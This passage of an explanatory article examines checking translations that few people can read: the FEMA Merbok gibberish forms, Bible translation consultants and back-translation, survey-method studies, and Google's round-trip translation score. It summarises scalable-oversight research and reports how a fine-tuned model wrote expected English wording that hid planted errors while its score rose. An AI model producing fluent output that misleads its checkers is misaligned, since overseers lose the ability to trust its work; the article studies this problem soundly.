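# Overseeing AI output in domains with almost no qualified human checkers

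## The problem of checking output that almost nobody can read

AI systems now translate, transcribe and restore text in many languages and scripts that few people can read, and in some that nobody can. The usual safeguard is a qualified checker, a person who can judge the output against the original without relying on the AI. Where qualified checkers are scarce, organisations fall back on indirect checks. They translate the output back, compare several models, inspect a small sample, or test the system on texts whose meaning they already know. AI safety researchers who work on scalable oversight study the broader problem of how to supervise AI systems on work that the supervisors cannot reliably judge unaided.

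The problem of checking work that almost nobody can read existed in translation before AI. A disaster-relief contract in Alaska shows that translations can go unchecked even where thousands of people could have checked them.

### The Merbok forms

In September 2022 the remnants of Typhoon Merbok flooded villages along Alaska's west coast, and the US Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) had to tell people how to apply for aid. It hired Accent on Languages, a California company, to translate news releases and brochures into two Alaska Native languages, Iñupiaq and Yugtun (also called Central Yup'ik). About 3,000 people speak Iñupiaq, and about 10,000 people on the Yukon-Kuskokwim Delta learn Yugtun before English.

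Both sets of texts were nonsense. KYUK, the public radio station in the town of Bethel, made the story public in *Lost in translation*. The Yup'ik version of the heading "State News Desk" read "when she said so, the dog ran farther off from the curtain." A passage about the Small Business Administration became a remark about drawing a line on the ice. Thiessen (2023) took the headline *‘Your husband is a polar bear, skinny’* from another line of the paperwork. Gary Holton, a linguist who had documented Alaska Native languages for decades, searched an online archive and found that the phrases came from field notes a researcher collected in the 1940s on Russia's Chukotka Peninsula, across the Bering Strait. Someone had copied and shuffled them. At least one of the Iñupiaq brochures used the syllabic characters of Inuktitut, a language of northeastern Canada, and Inuktitut speakers there could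 make no sense of it either.

Nothing in the reporting shows that AI produced any of these translations. The Yup'ik evidence points to copying from a book, and KYUK's *Company to refund FEMA for botched Yup'ik and Iñupiaq translations* (2023) left open how or why it happened. In MultiLingual's *Gibberish translations marred disaster relief effort in Alaska*, the company said it had relied in good faith on its translators and "that trust was broken".

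FEMA could not see the fault because the people handling the documents could not read them. Tom Kempton, an agency spokesman, told KYUK that he had been suspicious from the start, since the Iñupiaq text looked to him "all, like, hieroglyphic". People can spot such clues without knowing the language, and the City of Philadelphia's *Translation Quality Handbook* has a checklist for doing so. The fault was harder to spot in the Yup'ik forms because they had plausible-looking words in familiar letters. Holton told Thiessen that the result "looked like Yup'ik but made no sense".

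Anyone who knew the languages could easily see that the translations were bad. Julia Jimmie, a Yup'ik speaker who translates for KYUK, saw that the words made no sense, and Holton told High Country News, a magazine covering the western United States, that spotting the copying "didn't take 30 seconds". According to the same article, the translation trade has no formal certification, and agency staff rarely double-check the finished product. So FEMA trusted the company, the company trusted its translators, and no competent reader checked the text before it reached the public. Staff of Alaska's congressional delegation came across the bad Iñupiaq text in October, at the largest annual gathering of Alaska Natives, and staff from two of the offices told FEMA that its translations had problems. By then the text had already gone out to radio stations and newspapers.

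FEMA took the documents off its website and hired an Alaska-based company. Accent on Languages refunded $3,385.13, the amount it had billed for the two languages. People disagree about how much harm the forms did. FEMA said nobody lost aid because of them, and Holton noted that many residents can struggle through an English version. Tara Sweeney, an Iñupiaq former assistant secretary of Indian Affairs, called what happened a denial of services. FEMA's claim is hard to test because a person who gave up on an unreadable form would leave little trace in its records.

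In September 2023, the civil rights office of the Department of Homeland Security, FEMA's parent department, told FEMA it was investigating whether the problems were systemic, according to Alaska Public Media's *FEMA under investigation after 'unintelligible' Merbok relief information was sent*. Spending records showed nearly $480,000 in other FEMA contracts with the same company. The outcome of the investigation is unclear. ProPublica reported that the department shut the office in March 2025, which froze about 600 investigations. The office still exists, with about 40 staff, and the Immigration Policy Tracking Project notes that it now accepts complaints only in English.

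FEMA told High Country News in 2025 that it now uses only Alaska-based vendors for Alaska Native languages and requires a second quality review of every translation. This is a sensible fix if the second reviewer reads the right language, but that can't be assumed. A federal voter registration form that should have been in Yugtun was in Siberian Yupik, a related language with about a tenth as many speakers, and a reviewer who knew only Siberian Yupik might have approved it.

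### Typhoon Halong and the question of AI

In October 2025 the remnants of another storm, Typhoon Halong, displaced more than 1,500 people in the same region. The day before the federal disaster declaration, the Minneapolis company Prisma International advertised for translators of Yup'ik, Iñupiaq and other Alaska Native languages to produce written translations with a computer-assisted translation tool. Prisma had contracted with FEMA more than 30 times, and on its website it describes tools that "combine AI and human expertise".

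Prisma did not answer the magazine's questions, but it states on its website that clients can choose human translators only and that an internal policy governs its use of AI. FEMA would not confirm whether it planned to use Prisma in Alaska and did not directly address whether it had rules on AI translation. There is no public evidence that anyone gave Halong survivors machine-translated forms.

The Yup'ik speakers whom Prisma approached had doubts about accuracy. One of them, Jimmie, who would have been glad to translate directly for FEMA, wrote, "I think that AI would have problems translating Yup'ik." Sally Samson, a professor of Yup'ik language and culture, doubted that a system could master Yugtun syntax, and worried that even a correct text would lose the way Yup'ik speakers address elders and one another. Morgan Gray, a Chickasaw policy analyst, raised a separate objection about ownership,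 arguing that a tribal nation needs full information about how a company will use its language data, and the right to refuse. More accurate translation would not resolve this objection and might strengthen it, since the improvement would probably come from the work of Native translators. The communities were not simply against the technology. KYUK's *Halong highlights questions around use of AI for translating Indigenous languages* mentions Indigenous engineers who build their own language tools.

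Qualified people were available. The State of Alaska's *2025 West Coast Storm Newsletter* (2026) describes a Yup'ik speaker interpreting for evacuees in Anchorage shelters using a new glossary of behavioural health terms. FEMA's Alaska call centre also had Yup'ik interpreters, but only for 13 of the 47.5 hours it was open each week, according to the schedule in the Alaska Bar Association's *Legal Help for Those Impacted by Typhoon Halong* (2026).

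That shortage makes automated translation attractive. In July 2025 the Justice Department encouraged other agencies to consider AI and machine translation, according to Nextgov's *Justice pushes agencies to use AI-assisted translations, when offering them at all* (2025). The department's memo left out the advice in the government's own guide to translation technology that "all translations should be checked by a competent human translator".

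Commercial systems cover far more languages than they handle well. Bansal, Brown and colleagues (2026), in *Is MT Ready for the Next Crisis or Pandemic?*, tested Google, Microsoft and two language models on pandemic-related sentences. Their material did not include Yup'ik, but many of its languages were low-resource, meaning they had little digital text, and especially little translated text, for training or testing models. Commercial services now cover 34 of the 35 languages in the collection. The researchers scored the output with BLEU, which measures on a scale of 0 to 100 how far a translation's wording overlaps with a trusted human translation of the same text. They took 30 as the rough threshold for usable output. The best score was 46 from Khmer into English but 18.5 from English into Khmer, a level at which, by the usual rule of thumb, the gist is hard to get.

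BLEU scores for different target languages are not strictly comparable, and these were 2025 systems, so the size of the gap deserves some caution. Still, an English-speaking official who tries out such a tool by reading its English will see better translations than the Khmer speaker gets.

### Three situations

Cases of this kind have different remedies, so grouping them all under "no one can check" would be a mistake.

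In the Merbok case, ten thousand people could have rejected the Yup'ik forms, and one of them could have done it in an afternoon, but nobody asked them to check. The contract did not require a Yup'ik reader to review the text before it went out. Some machine-written articles in small-language editions of Wikipedia raise the same issue.

In other domains a few experts exist, but their time is limited. Few scholars can judge a translation of an ancient medical treatise or a merchant's letter on a clay tablet, and a model can produce more pages in a day than they could check in a year. Asking them is still right, but it is hard to decide which pages they should read and how far their verdict on those pages applies to the rest.

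Nobody can read an undeciphered script, so a project can't hire someone who can. Any check has to rely on something other than a person's understanding of the text, such as a newly found bilingual inscription or a prediction that later finds could contradict.

Where a text falls among these depends partly on who has it. Kempton could read the forms no better than an undeciphered script. An organisation that assumes almost nobody can read a text because its own staff can't will look for complicated technical checks when it only needs to phone someone who can read it.

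### Scalable oversight

The research literature has two main definitions of scalable oversight, and *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) quotes both. Amodei and colleagues, who introduced the problem in 2016, asked how to make effective use of a limited amount of human oversight when training AI, which describes a field with few experts. In 2022, Bowman and colleagues wrote of supervising systems that may outperform people on most of the skills a task requires, which is closer to a text that no human can read. The Merbok forms fit neither definition, because human judgement was plentiful and far better than the work it would have judged.

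Bodkin and colleagues, who write about AI-generated code, argue that the volume of output threatens to overwhelm human oversight long before AI produces anything experts can't understand. Translation seems to support this, because most unchecked machine translation is probably in languages that many people speak.

*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) lists several techniques that researchers have proposed: adversarial protocols, AI feedback based on written principles, supervising each reasoning step, and splitting hard judgements into parts that people can manage. "Sandwiching" experiments test such ideas by having non-experts supervise a model and experts grade the outcome. Bodkin and colleagues found no documented case of a leading AI company using these protocols in production.

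*Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (2025) deals with tasks beyond any single expert by combining a few full answers with many weaker judgements of the form "it is not this one". KYUK's reporters in Alaska gathered judgements of this kind. Sources on Nelson Island told them that the text was not Central Yup'ik, a source in Chevak said it was not Cup'ik, and speakers of Siberian Yupik could not follow it either. Together, these responses discredited the text without any of the sources having to identify what it was.

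### Why fluency misleads

Translation researchers distinguish fluency, how well a text reads, from adequacy, how much of the source's information it conveys. Anyone who knows the target language can judge fluency, but judging adequacy also requires access to the source. Readers without that access tend to judge adequacy by fluency.

A human translator who turns a difficult Greek passage into smooth, specific English has usually understood it, while one who is lost tends to write something halting or vague. Fluency is weaker evidence of understanding in a language model, which learns to write by predicting likely text and can produce a good English sentence whether or not it has made sense of the original. Fluent, plausible output that the source does not support is called hallucination, and it may look no different from the best passages on the page.

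By this measure the Merbok forms were an easy case, because they were bad enough for any reader to reject. Suppose instead that a system had produced a form in good Yup'ik with the wrong application deadline. That would be a critical error, a mistake serious enough to make a passage untrustworthy for its purpose, but a Yup'ik speaker who never saw the English would have had no reason to object.

People who cannot read the translation also do poorly at catching such errors. In *Should I Share this Translation?*, Ki, Duh and Carpuat (2025) asked 73 English speakers with little Spanish whether Spanish translations of COVID-19 guidance were safe to pass to a neighbour. Half of the 20 examples needed review. Participants were better at recognising the good translations than the faulty ones, and only 25 of them got more than 70 percent right overall, where guessing would yield 50. Some aids helped,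 most of all a table of questions answered twice, once from the English original and once from a machine translation of the Spanish back into English. Highlighting suspected errors made no significant difference. The study used Spanish, which machines handle well, and in Yup'ik the aids themselves would be suspect.

### Five ways of checking

In back-translation, a person translates the finished text back into a language the checker knows, ideally without having seen the original, and the checker compares the two. This would have exposed the errors in the Merbok forms on the first page, because the dog and the curtain would have appeared in the English. Machine-translation researchers also use the term for having a model translate ordinary text to create artificial sentence pairs, which are used to train systems, not to check translations.

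In round-trip translation, machines translate a text into another language and then back, so that the result can be compared with the original. This is cheap and doesn't require anyone who speaks the target language. But a mismatch may come from the second translation, and a match can hide an error in the first that the second happened to undo. Ki and colleagues, who call this "backtranslation", found that it helped their participants, but they also cite an earlier experiment in which it made people more confident in their decisions without making those decisions more accurate.

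Cross-model agreement means counting the same answer from several models as evidence that the answer is right. This evidence is less reliable when errors are correlated, meaning that different checkers tend to make mistakes on the same items. For example, models trained on the same few texts in a small language may all repeat the same wrong word, in which case a third model's agreement adds very little evidence.

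In a sparse expert audit, an expert inspects a small sample to draw conclusions about the whole. If the expert reads 60 random passages and finds no critical errors, almost 5 percent of all passages could still contain one, at the usual 95 percent confidence level.

A known-answer test uses items whose correct answers the testers have but the system does not. It measures how well the system does on material like the test items, but it does not work if the answers have leaked into the training data. Bansal and colleagues suspected such a leak when scores for several widely spoken languages were above 55, which they thought was too good to be real.

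## Bible translation consultants and human back-translation

The official checker of a new Bible translation, called a translation consultant, often does not speak the language of the text. The *Statement of Qualifications for Translation Consultants* (2024), shared by the member agencies of the Forum of Bible Agencies International, requires competence in the Hebrew or Greek of the passage and familiarity with the language family of the translation. Speaking a language of the translation team is only "preferable".

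The agencies divide the checking. Native speakers judge whether the text is clear and natural, and the consultant uses a back-translation to judge whether its meaning matches the original. The process can therefore work without any one qualified checker who reads both the Greek and the new translation, though some teams do have one. United Bible Societies' *Quality in Bible Translation* (2023), a position paper from the international fellowship of Bible societies, requires each team to include someone with good access to the Hebrew and Greek, who may be an outsider rather than one of the translators.

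### From draft to approval

Native speakers of the target language write the draft. At United Bible Societies, they work from the Hebrew or Greek text, with word-by-word glosses as needed, along with a fairly literal modern translation and a freer one. The team members then check one another's work. They can easily spot a skipped verse or an unnatural sentence, but if they have all misunderstood a passage in the same way, they will approve the mistake. The checking manual from unfoldingWord, a publisher of free translation resources, describes a beginner who was puzzled at being told to check his draft, since he spoke his own language perfectly, but his fluency did not prove that he had understood the source.

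The next step is back-translation, which Pawlowski (2024), in *Scripture Forge Newsletter*, describes as a separate step for a translator who took no part in the drafting. (Scripture Forge is an online translation platform from SIL Global, a Christian organisation that works on minority languages.) Drafters who left out a word or chose a misleading one are likely to supply the meaning they intended when they put the verse back into English, so the consultant will see that meaning instead of what they wrote. For the same reason, back-translators should work without other Bibles open. If there is no written back-translation, then under the instructions on Door43, an online library for translators, an uninvolved speaker produces one aloud, pausing after each short segment for the checker's questions.

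It is easier to find a back-translator who is independent of the drafter than one who doesn't already know the Bible. Someone who has gone to church for forty years knows the parable of the lost sheep and may write down the familiar version without noticing that the draft differs.

Many languages have one form of "we" that includes the listener and another that does not, and Pawlowski uses this distinction to show what a back-translation can reveal. In Luke's Gospel, ten men with leprosy call to Jesus, "have mercy on us". If the draft uses the inclusive form, the men are counting Jesus among the people who need mercy. A careful back-translator writes "have mercy on us (you and us)", and any consultant will see the problem. If the back-translator writes only "us", the English reads perfectly and the consultant can't see the error.

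Unnatural language is harder to catch through back-translation. If a drafter has followed an English Bible word by word, the words may all be real but in an order no speaker would use. A helpful back-translator works out the meaning and writes a normal English sentence, which may match the consultant's Bible almost exactly because the draft used English word order. Copying English more closely can therefore make the back-translation look better. Idioms cause a similar problem. Paul tells the Romans that by feeding a hungry enemy they will "heap burning coals on his head". A literal translation comes back as the same English phrase, even if listeners take it as advice to torture people.

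The consultant compares the back-translation with the Hebrew or Greek and discusses the discrepancies with the translators, who often notice further problems as they talk. This can expose missing phrases, added explanations and misread passages, or show that the mistake is only in the English back-translation. United Bible Societies is wary of relying on written back-translations because, at worst, the consultant reads only an English Bible and the back-translation, and never examines the source or the new translation. Its own consultants more often use software that puts a gloss under each word of the translation, and talk through the passage with the translators.

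The agencies also differ on how much to check. Consultants at some organisations go through every word, while those at United Bible Societies often spot-check the work of teams they trust, partly so that responsibility stays with the translators. The Forum's *Basic Principles and Procedures for Bible Translation* (2017) lists checking the entire text as best practice for sign languages. Consultants who choose passages by judgement may well find more errors than they would in a random sample, but they cannot use the result to estimate the error rate in the rest of the book.

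Comprehension testing uses people who had no part in the translation. In the procedure from Bible Translation Tools, another online library, someone reads a new chapter aloud to members of the community and asks them prepared questions, which they must answer from what they have just heard, not from prior knowledge. This step is the most likely to catch the misunderstanding about burning coals, because a listener who has to explain what Paul wants done to an enemy will reveal it. But the test covers only the points the questions raise, and people who know the story can answer correctly from memory even when told not to. The Forum's sign-language standards recommend at least three people at each session and a mix of Christians and non-Christians. The non-Christians are probably more useful listeners, since they are less likely to know the answers already.

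The team then revises. The order of steps varies, and United Bible Societies puts community testing before the consultant's review. Member agencies of the Forum commit to assessing each translation in the light of a consultant's review "or equivalent process", and for sign languages a certified consultant must approve the text. If someone changes a verse late in the process, the existing back-translation no longer matches it, and a new mistake can reach print unless somebody back-translates the verse again.

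### Evidence from survey research

Survey researchers have the same problem when they translate questionnaires into languages they cannot read, and they have run experiments on it. Their standard method has long been back-translation, which the cross-cultural psychologist Richard Brislin set out in 1970.

Sinaiko and Brislin (1973), in *Evaluating Language Translation*, warned that an incompetent back-translator can misinterpret a perfect translation and that a good back-translator can "correct" a poor translation. They wanted other techniques used alongside back-translation, such as asking people to read the translated passage and answer questions about it. Bible translators do something close to this with their listeners.

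In *Assessing the use of back translation* (2017), Dorothée Behr, a survey methodologist at the German research institute GESIS, examined back-translation using records from the 2012 European Quality of Life Survey. She had additional people repeat the official comparison between the original and the back-translation, and they did not consistently find the same flaws. She also had native speakers check the translations directly. Back-translation had uncovered some real problems, but it had also raised quite a few false alarms and missed many other problems.

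Behr and Hanke (2019), in *Assessment of Questionnaire Translations*, give German examples from the study that show how each of these happens. The comparison exposed a real error in a question about charities, where "campaigning" came back as "election campaigning" because the translator had used *Wahlkampf*, a word for political campaigns. In another item, "downhearted and depressed" came back as "low and depressed", which looks fine, but the German word was *depressiv*, which suggests a clinical condition more than a bad mood. The back-translation hid this because "depressed" is the obvious English for *depressiv* and covers both meanings, not because anyone had smoothed anything over. The false alarm came from "a club, society or an association", which came back as "an association, a collective or a federation" although the German was acceptable.

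The main alternative to back-translation is team review. The University of Michigan's survey guidelines recommend a version in which translators draft independently, reviewers go through the drafts with them, and an adjudicator decides when the text is ready to test on respondents. The team discusses the wording in the target language, which a back-translation panel may never look at.

*How does back translation fare against team translation?* (Behr and Braun, 2023) compared the two approaches on English-to-German questions from an international social survey. Both started from the same initial translations, in which the researchers had identified 29 issues. None of the 29 remained after team review, and 22 remained after back-translation. The researchers then tested 15 items in a web survey, showing different versions to different groups. Answers differed significantly on five items, but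 the researchers could clearly trace only one of those differences to an error left by back-translation.

So back-translation did far worse on the text but only slightly worse on the data. The small difference in the data is less reassuring for Bible translators than for pollsters, because a survey can produce a usable average from a clumsy question, while someone reading a clumsy verse has only that verse to go on. The figure of 22 out of 29 deserves some caution because it comes from one language pair, and because Behr and Hanke, when they presented the plan for such an experiment in 2019, expected the team method to win and cautioned that the people at each stage could matter as much as the method.

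An earlier experiment supports the same conclusion. In *Cross-cultural adaptation of the Health Education Impact Questionnaire*, Epstein, Osborne and colleagues (2015) produced four French versions of a health questionnaire, with and without back-translation and with and without an expert committee, and assigned them at random to patients, including 1,168 with rheumatoid arthritis. All four versions performed well statistically, with no significant differences in item performance. The researchers concluded that back-translation had a moderate impact and that the committee helped to ensure accurate content. *Cultural adaptation and validation of the Attribution Questionnaire*, a Swedish study, likewise credited its expert committee, not back-translation, with finding the problems of meaning.

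Defenders reply that nobody should use back-translation alone. Kulis, Whittaker and colleagues (2017), in *Reviewing back translation reports of questionnaires*, report a general consensus among the main players that reviewing the back-translation is an important step. At the European cancer research organisation whose practice they describe, this review comes after the forward translation and its reconciliation, and before pilot testing. Ozolins, Hale and colleagues, in *Translation and back-translation methodology in health research*, criticise medical researchers' careless use of the technique, but also suggest improvements and name situations where other methods fit better.

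Back-translation also allows a check by someone who can't read the target language, which team review does not. *Assessing HPV-related quality of life among Iranian women* used two back-translators who had not seen the original questionnaire, followed by an expert committee and a pretest. The English back-translation then went to the questionnaire's original developer, who could check it without reading any Persian. A Bible consultant is in much the same position. Team review worked so well in German because people who are expert in both English and German are easy to find. For many of the languages that still lack a Bible, a team could review its draft against an English or French translation, but probably could not find several members who also read Hebrew. The survey evidence is a good reason for the agencies to put more effort into team review and listener tests, but it doesn't show that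 these can replace the consultant.

### AI drafts and automated checks

SIL Global says consultants are becoming scarcer while the number of projects grows. *AI in Bible Translation* (Dekker, 2025) cites a June 2025 count of 2,660 languages whose speakers have inadequate access to Scripture. According to Evangelicals Now's *Translating the Bible with AI*, agencies want 95 percent of people to have access to a full Bible in their own language by 2033.

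AI has entered Bible translation mainly through drafting. According to SIL's *Understanding Draft Generation*, the system in Scripture Forge learns to write in a new language by comparing the books a team has already translated with the same books in a language it was already trained on. It then drafts the next book. Jang's *The Impact of AI on Bible Translation* reports that nearly 500 projects are using the feature or preparing to use it. The system typically translates from a modern Bible, which conflicts with the United Bible Societies' principle that translators begin by engaging with the source text themselves. The organization stressed in 2023 that AI made this principle particularly important.

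Jang, a consultant who trains teams to use the tool, finds that the drafts often sound surprisingly natural to translators, which can hide local errors of meaning. Dekker also reports that teams see more naturalness than accuracy. Native speakers are best at noticing when something sounds wrong, so they are less likely to catch errors that sound natural. More of the checking therefore depends on comparing the draft with the source, and few experts can do that.

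Results vary a lot by language. In *AI Drafting of Scriptures*, Wade (2025) tested the tool on Apal, a language of Papua New Guinea, after training it on Genesis, Exodus and most of the New Testament. She compared its drafts of Ruth and Jonah with the final versions and found them little more than 50 percent accurate. She therefore judged the tool, as it stood at the end of 2024, not worth using. A national translator on the project disagreed because he saw the value in working through the book, however the draft was produced. Later versions may do better, but Apal had far more translated text to train on than a language has at the start of a project.

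According to Bible History Daily, the first draft is only about 10 percent of the work, so faster drafting alone would not save much time. This is why there is interest in automated checking. SIL's main tool for this is AQuA (Augmented Quality Assessment), which *Artificial Intelligence Tools as Quality Assessment Copilots* (Whitenack, Simons and colleagues, 2023) presents as an assistant to human checkers. AQuA compares a draft with a reference translation and colours each verse on a heat map according to how closely the words and meanings correspond. It also marks words that seem to be missing or extra. SIL's *Translation Team Discovers Incomplete Verse Just Before Publishing* describes a case in which AQuA caught an omission that human checkers had missed.

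Software is well suited to catching this sort of error, because people get tired over thousands of verses and a gap can be measured. AQuA also flags some passages that are fine, although according to Bible History Daily there is a good chance that a flagged passage has a real problem. A consultant still can't tell from this how many errors are in the unflagged verses. One who is short of time and reads only the flagged verses in effect lets the tool approve the rest.

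The agencies' written policies keep decisions with people. Scripture Forge's *Guidelines for New Testament Draft Generation* include green, yellow and red estimates of draft quality, which teams are told to use for planning and not as quality checks. Experienced translators must review every draft. The *AI Drafting Guide* from Seed Company, another translation agency, has teams evaluate trial drafts with their consultant and then continue the full quality process. Wycliffe Associates adopted a position in March 2025 that AI should never replace human decision-making. Jang wants humans to have the final say on exegesis and theology, and thinks translators need experience of translating by hand before they can judge a machine's draft. That experience may become harder to get as fewer translators draft by hand. In a related field study, *A Study of Equivalence in Methods of Using AI-Generated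 Drafts*, Duncan and colleagues (2025) compared drafting by hand, editing an AI draft and only consulting one, and tested how well the translators understood the passage afterwards.

Scripture Forge can now draft back-translations as well as translations, and this is the change that most affects checking. If a team has translated four Gospels and back-translated three of them into English, the system learns from those three and drafts an English back-translation of the fourth for a person to edit. One translator told Pawlowski that this halved the effort of producing a good back-translation. SIL finds that these drafts are usually much better than the system's drafts in the local language.

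They are also less independent. Suppose the team's word for "grace" means "luck", and the person who back-translated the early books knew what the team intended and wrote "grace". The system would learn that pairing and repeat it in every later book, where a newcomer might have written "luck" and alerted the consultant. If a model trained on the same books also drafted the translation, the two could share the mistake, and machines would do both the translation and the back-translation, apart from the human editor's corrections. That editor would see the expected English before reading the verse.

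## Google's thousand-language translator and machine round trips

A Bible agency needs a back-translator for each language it works in. In 2022, a Google team building machine translation for more than a thousand languages could not feasibly collect even a small set of human translations in each. For most of the languages, the team instead had the system translate its own output back into English and compared the result with the original.

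*Building Machine Translation Systems for the Next Thousand Languages* (Bapna, Caswell and colleagues, 2022) describes the project. Widely available translation systems then covered about 100 languages, heavily skewed towards European ones. Google Translate offered Corsican, which has fewer than a million native speakers, but not Bhojpuri, which has about 51 million.

Translation systems normally learn from pairs of sentences that mean the same thing in two languages. Google had enough of these pairs for about 100 languages. For the other thousand, it had only web text without translations. It trained one large model on both kinds of text and relied on the model to apply what it learned from the first group of languages to the second.

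The team collected reference translations for 38 of the new languages, 1,200 sentences in each, and asked human raters to grade the output in 28. After consulting native speakers about a shortlist of 30, it added 24 languages to Google Translate. The hundreds of languages outside these groups needed reference-free evaluation, judging a translation without a trusted one to compare it with.

### The score, step by step

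Google named its score RTTLangIDChrF, after its three ingredients: round-trip translation, language identification and a text-similarity measure called chrF. For Quechua, the computation would run like this:

1. The model translates a set of English sentences into Quechua.
2. A separate program guesses the language of each result, and the team discards any result that the program does not label as Quechua. If fewer than 10 percent survive, Quechua gets no valid score.
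3. The model translates the surviving sentences back into English.
4. chrF compares each returned sentence with the English original.

Without the second step, a model could get a perfect score by leaving the English untouched. In the first experiment in *Quality Estimation Using Round-trip Translation with Sentence Embeddings* (2021), the system copied some sentences word for word, mostly ones made up of names of books, people and places. This was one reason round-trip scores had a correlation of only 0.07 with human ratings.

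chrF counts the short runs of characters that two texts share. Precision (P) is the share of runs in the returned text that also occur in the original, and recall (R) is the share of runs in the original that also occur in the returned text. Both are averages over runs of one to six characters, ignoring spaces. The formula combines them on a scale of 0 to 100:

chrF = 100 × (1 + β²) × P × R ÷ (β² × P + R)

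The usual value of β is 2, which gives recall more weight than precision.

Suppose "hot soup" comes back as "hot soap". Six of the seven letters match, as do four of the six pairs, three of the five triples, two of the four runs of four, one of the three runs of five and neither run of six. The phrases are equally long, so P and R both average 0.49, and the score is 49. If the phrase had come back as "hot broth", which is nearly right, it would have scored only 18. chrF measures spelling, so a wrong word lowers the score only to the extent that its letters differ from those of the right word. Over hundreds of sentences, though, a good system will still tend to outscore a bad one.

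Google had a good reason to prefer chrF to BLEU, which matches whole words. In Kalaallisut, the main language of Greenland, "Without my car, I wouldn't be able to get to work" takes two very long words. If a translation had one wrong ending, BLEU would count half of its words as wrong, while chrF would still count the rest of the letters as correct.

### What the score was worth

Of the thousand languages, 630 passed the 10 percent threshold. Among these, 268 scored above 30, which the team tentatively called "hopeful quality". The model scored at least 50 on 147 of them, which matched or beat its lowest score on any language it had learned from translated pairs.

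To test the round-trip score, the team compared it with ordinary chrF in 30 languages that had reference translations. The correlation was 0.46 for translation out of English and 0.30 for translation into English. For the smaller models that Google derived from the large one for practical use, it was 0.36 out of English and 0.80 into English. The smaller models' score was therefore a good guide to translations into English, which an English speaker could have read anyway, but a poor guide to translations into languages that perhaps nobody at the company could read.

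The comparison also depended on reference-based chrF, which was sometimes wrong. Output in Nigerian Pidgin scored around 60, which is very high. But human raters put 20 percent of it in the lowest category, "Nonsense/Wrong Language", and native speakers the team trusted called the translations unusable. The model had often written some other variety of English, which shares most of its letters with Pidgin.

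Bapna and colleagues said they had done only a "cursory analysis" of the score and advised scepticism. They wrote that a low score probably meant poor translation, but a high one "may well mean something other than high quality".

The score counts only sentences that pass the language filter, so it can be excellent even when 88 percent of the output is in the wrong language. The team therefore tried a strict version, which multiplies the score by the share of sentences that pass. With 12 percent passing, an average of 60 would drop to about 7. But the strict version also penalized output in the right language, because the language identifier could not reliably separate close relatives. Bosnian scored low because the identifier kept labelling the output as Croatian, and the two are often indistinguishable. Across the 30 languages, the strict score had almost no correlation with reference-based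 chrF out of English (0.12) and a negative one into English (−0.28).

Two months later, Meta published a system for about 200 languages and declined to use the score. In *No Language Left Behind*, Costa-jussà, Cross and colleagues (2022) object that nobody else could reproduce Google's results because Google had released neither the full language identifier nor the test sentences. They describe the lenient version of the score as "effectively cherry-picking" the sentences it evaluates. They also cite an earlier warning that round-trip quality may not correlate with translation quality at all.

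Meta instead paid professionals to translate a common set of sentences into every language it covered, and paid people to rate output in 86 translation directions. Scores computed by comparing output with the professional translations correlated at about 0.7 with those ratings. This is much better evidence than Google had for its round trips, but Meta covered a fifth as many languages, and for the rest Google had to choose between a weak score and no score.

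### Lion, alligator, lion

If a model translates "lion" into Twi, a language of Ghana, using the word for "alligator", and then translates that word back as "lion", the English returns unchanged and chrF is 100. The mistake wouldn't cause the language identifier to reject the sentence, because the word for "alligator" is also Twi. Only someone who reads Twi or has a dictionary would notice the mistake.

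Google's model confused animals when translating into English. For sentences meaning "I believe a lion is stronger than a tiger", its translation from Twi contained "the hyena's hotter than the elephant". In the translation from Dhivehi, the language of the Maldives, the tiger became a miniature crocodile, and the translation from Fulfulde, a West African language, was about a rabbit and a squirrel.

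*Bilex Rx* (2023), a paper on adding dictionaries to such systems, explains the cause. A model trained on translated pairs can match words directly, but one trained only on untranslated text has to infer a word's meaning from the words around it, and lions and alligators appear in much the same sentences. Human scholars have the same problem. Bapna and colleagues point out that we know the Etruscan words for most numbers up to ten, but not which of *huθ* and *śa* means four and which means six. Someone who consistently used the wrong guess could translate "four" into Etruscan and back any number of times without noticing the mistake.

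A round trip is most likely to miss these errors when both legs make the same one, and the training may encourage this. *Alligators All Around* (Nielsen, Caswell and colleagues, 2025) explains that Google's models were trained partly on artificial sentence pairs that the models had produced. If an early version swapped the names of two animals, later versions would have been trained on the swap.

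This 2025 study, also from Google, measured the confusions in 122 languages. The researchers listed common words in groups such as animals, colours, weekdays, months and numbers. Wherever a listed word appeared in a reference translation, they checked the machine's English for it. The English contained that word in 59.4 percent of cases, a different word from the same group in 3.8 percent, and neither in 36.9 percent. "Neither" covers harmless synonyms as well as errors, so the true error rate is uncertain. In the worst fifth of the languages, confusions rose to 8.3 percent against 49.6 percent correct, so when the machine produced a word from the right group, it was the wrong word about one time in seven.

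Some of these mistakes matter more than a wrong animal name. In one sentence translated from Udmurt, a language of Russia, a Monday-to-Saturday timetable became Monday to Friday. A large language model corrected this when the researchers gave it the translation and a 4,000-entry dictionary written by human translators. In the languages the system translated worst, the same method cut confusions from 8.3 to 4.8 percent. The average chrF score rose only from 45.3 to 46.3, so anyone watching chrF alone would hardly have noticed the improvement.

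The study counted confusions only in translation into English. Counting them in the other direction would require recognising every inflected form of a word. The Udmurt word for April, for example, changes its ending in the phrase "in April". Nielsen and colleagues did not run round trips either, so their figures suggest how many errors a round trip could hide, but not how many it would.

An experiment with farm machinery manuals comes closer to an answer. Oksanen (2026), in *INVAR-Agri*, planted 5,332 errors in published translations in 24 European languages, one per passage. Thirty hours became 300, "must" became "should", and "switch off" became "switch on". A small language model then translated each passage into English. An error counted as detected if the wrong value appeared in the English, because an English-speaking engineer could then spot it.

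The model's translations exposed 87 percent of the planted errors, excluding those that deleted a condition. Oksanen then trained the model further on other manuals from the same manufacturer, as a company might do to improve its translations, and detection fell to 67 percent. For errors that weakened an obligation, detection fell from 94 to 30 percent. The model had learned the usual English wording of such manuals and produced that instead of translating the text it was given. About a fifth of its translations of the unaltered text were now word-for-word copies of the English manual. Meanwhile, its chrF score rose from 50.9 to 70.7.

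The study used one small model and one manufacturer's manuals, and part of the fall came from output too garbled to count either way. Still, the result is direct evidence for the worry about Scripture Forge's machine-drafted back-translations, since a draft that restores the expected wording gives the human editor little reason to look again. The rise in chrF is the most troubling result, because someone choosing between the two models by this usual score would have picked the one whose back-translations hid more errors. In the same study, a version of the model trained to read both texts and report differences caught about 90 percent of the planted errors, but most of its alerts on real Finnish translations were false.

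### Somers's objection

Translation researchers distrusted round trips long before language models. Free translation websites had made the technique popular with journalists and web designers, and in *Round-Trip Translation*, Somers (2005) tested whether specialists were right to distrust it.

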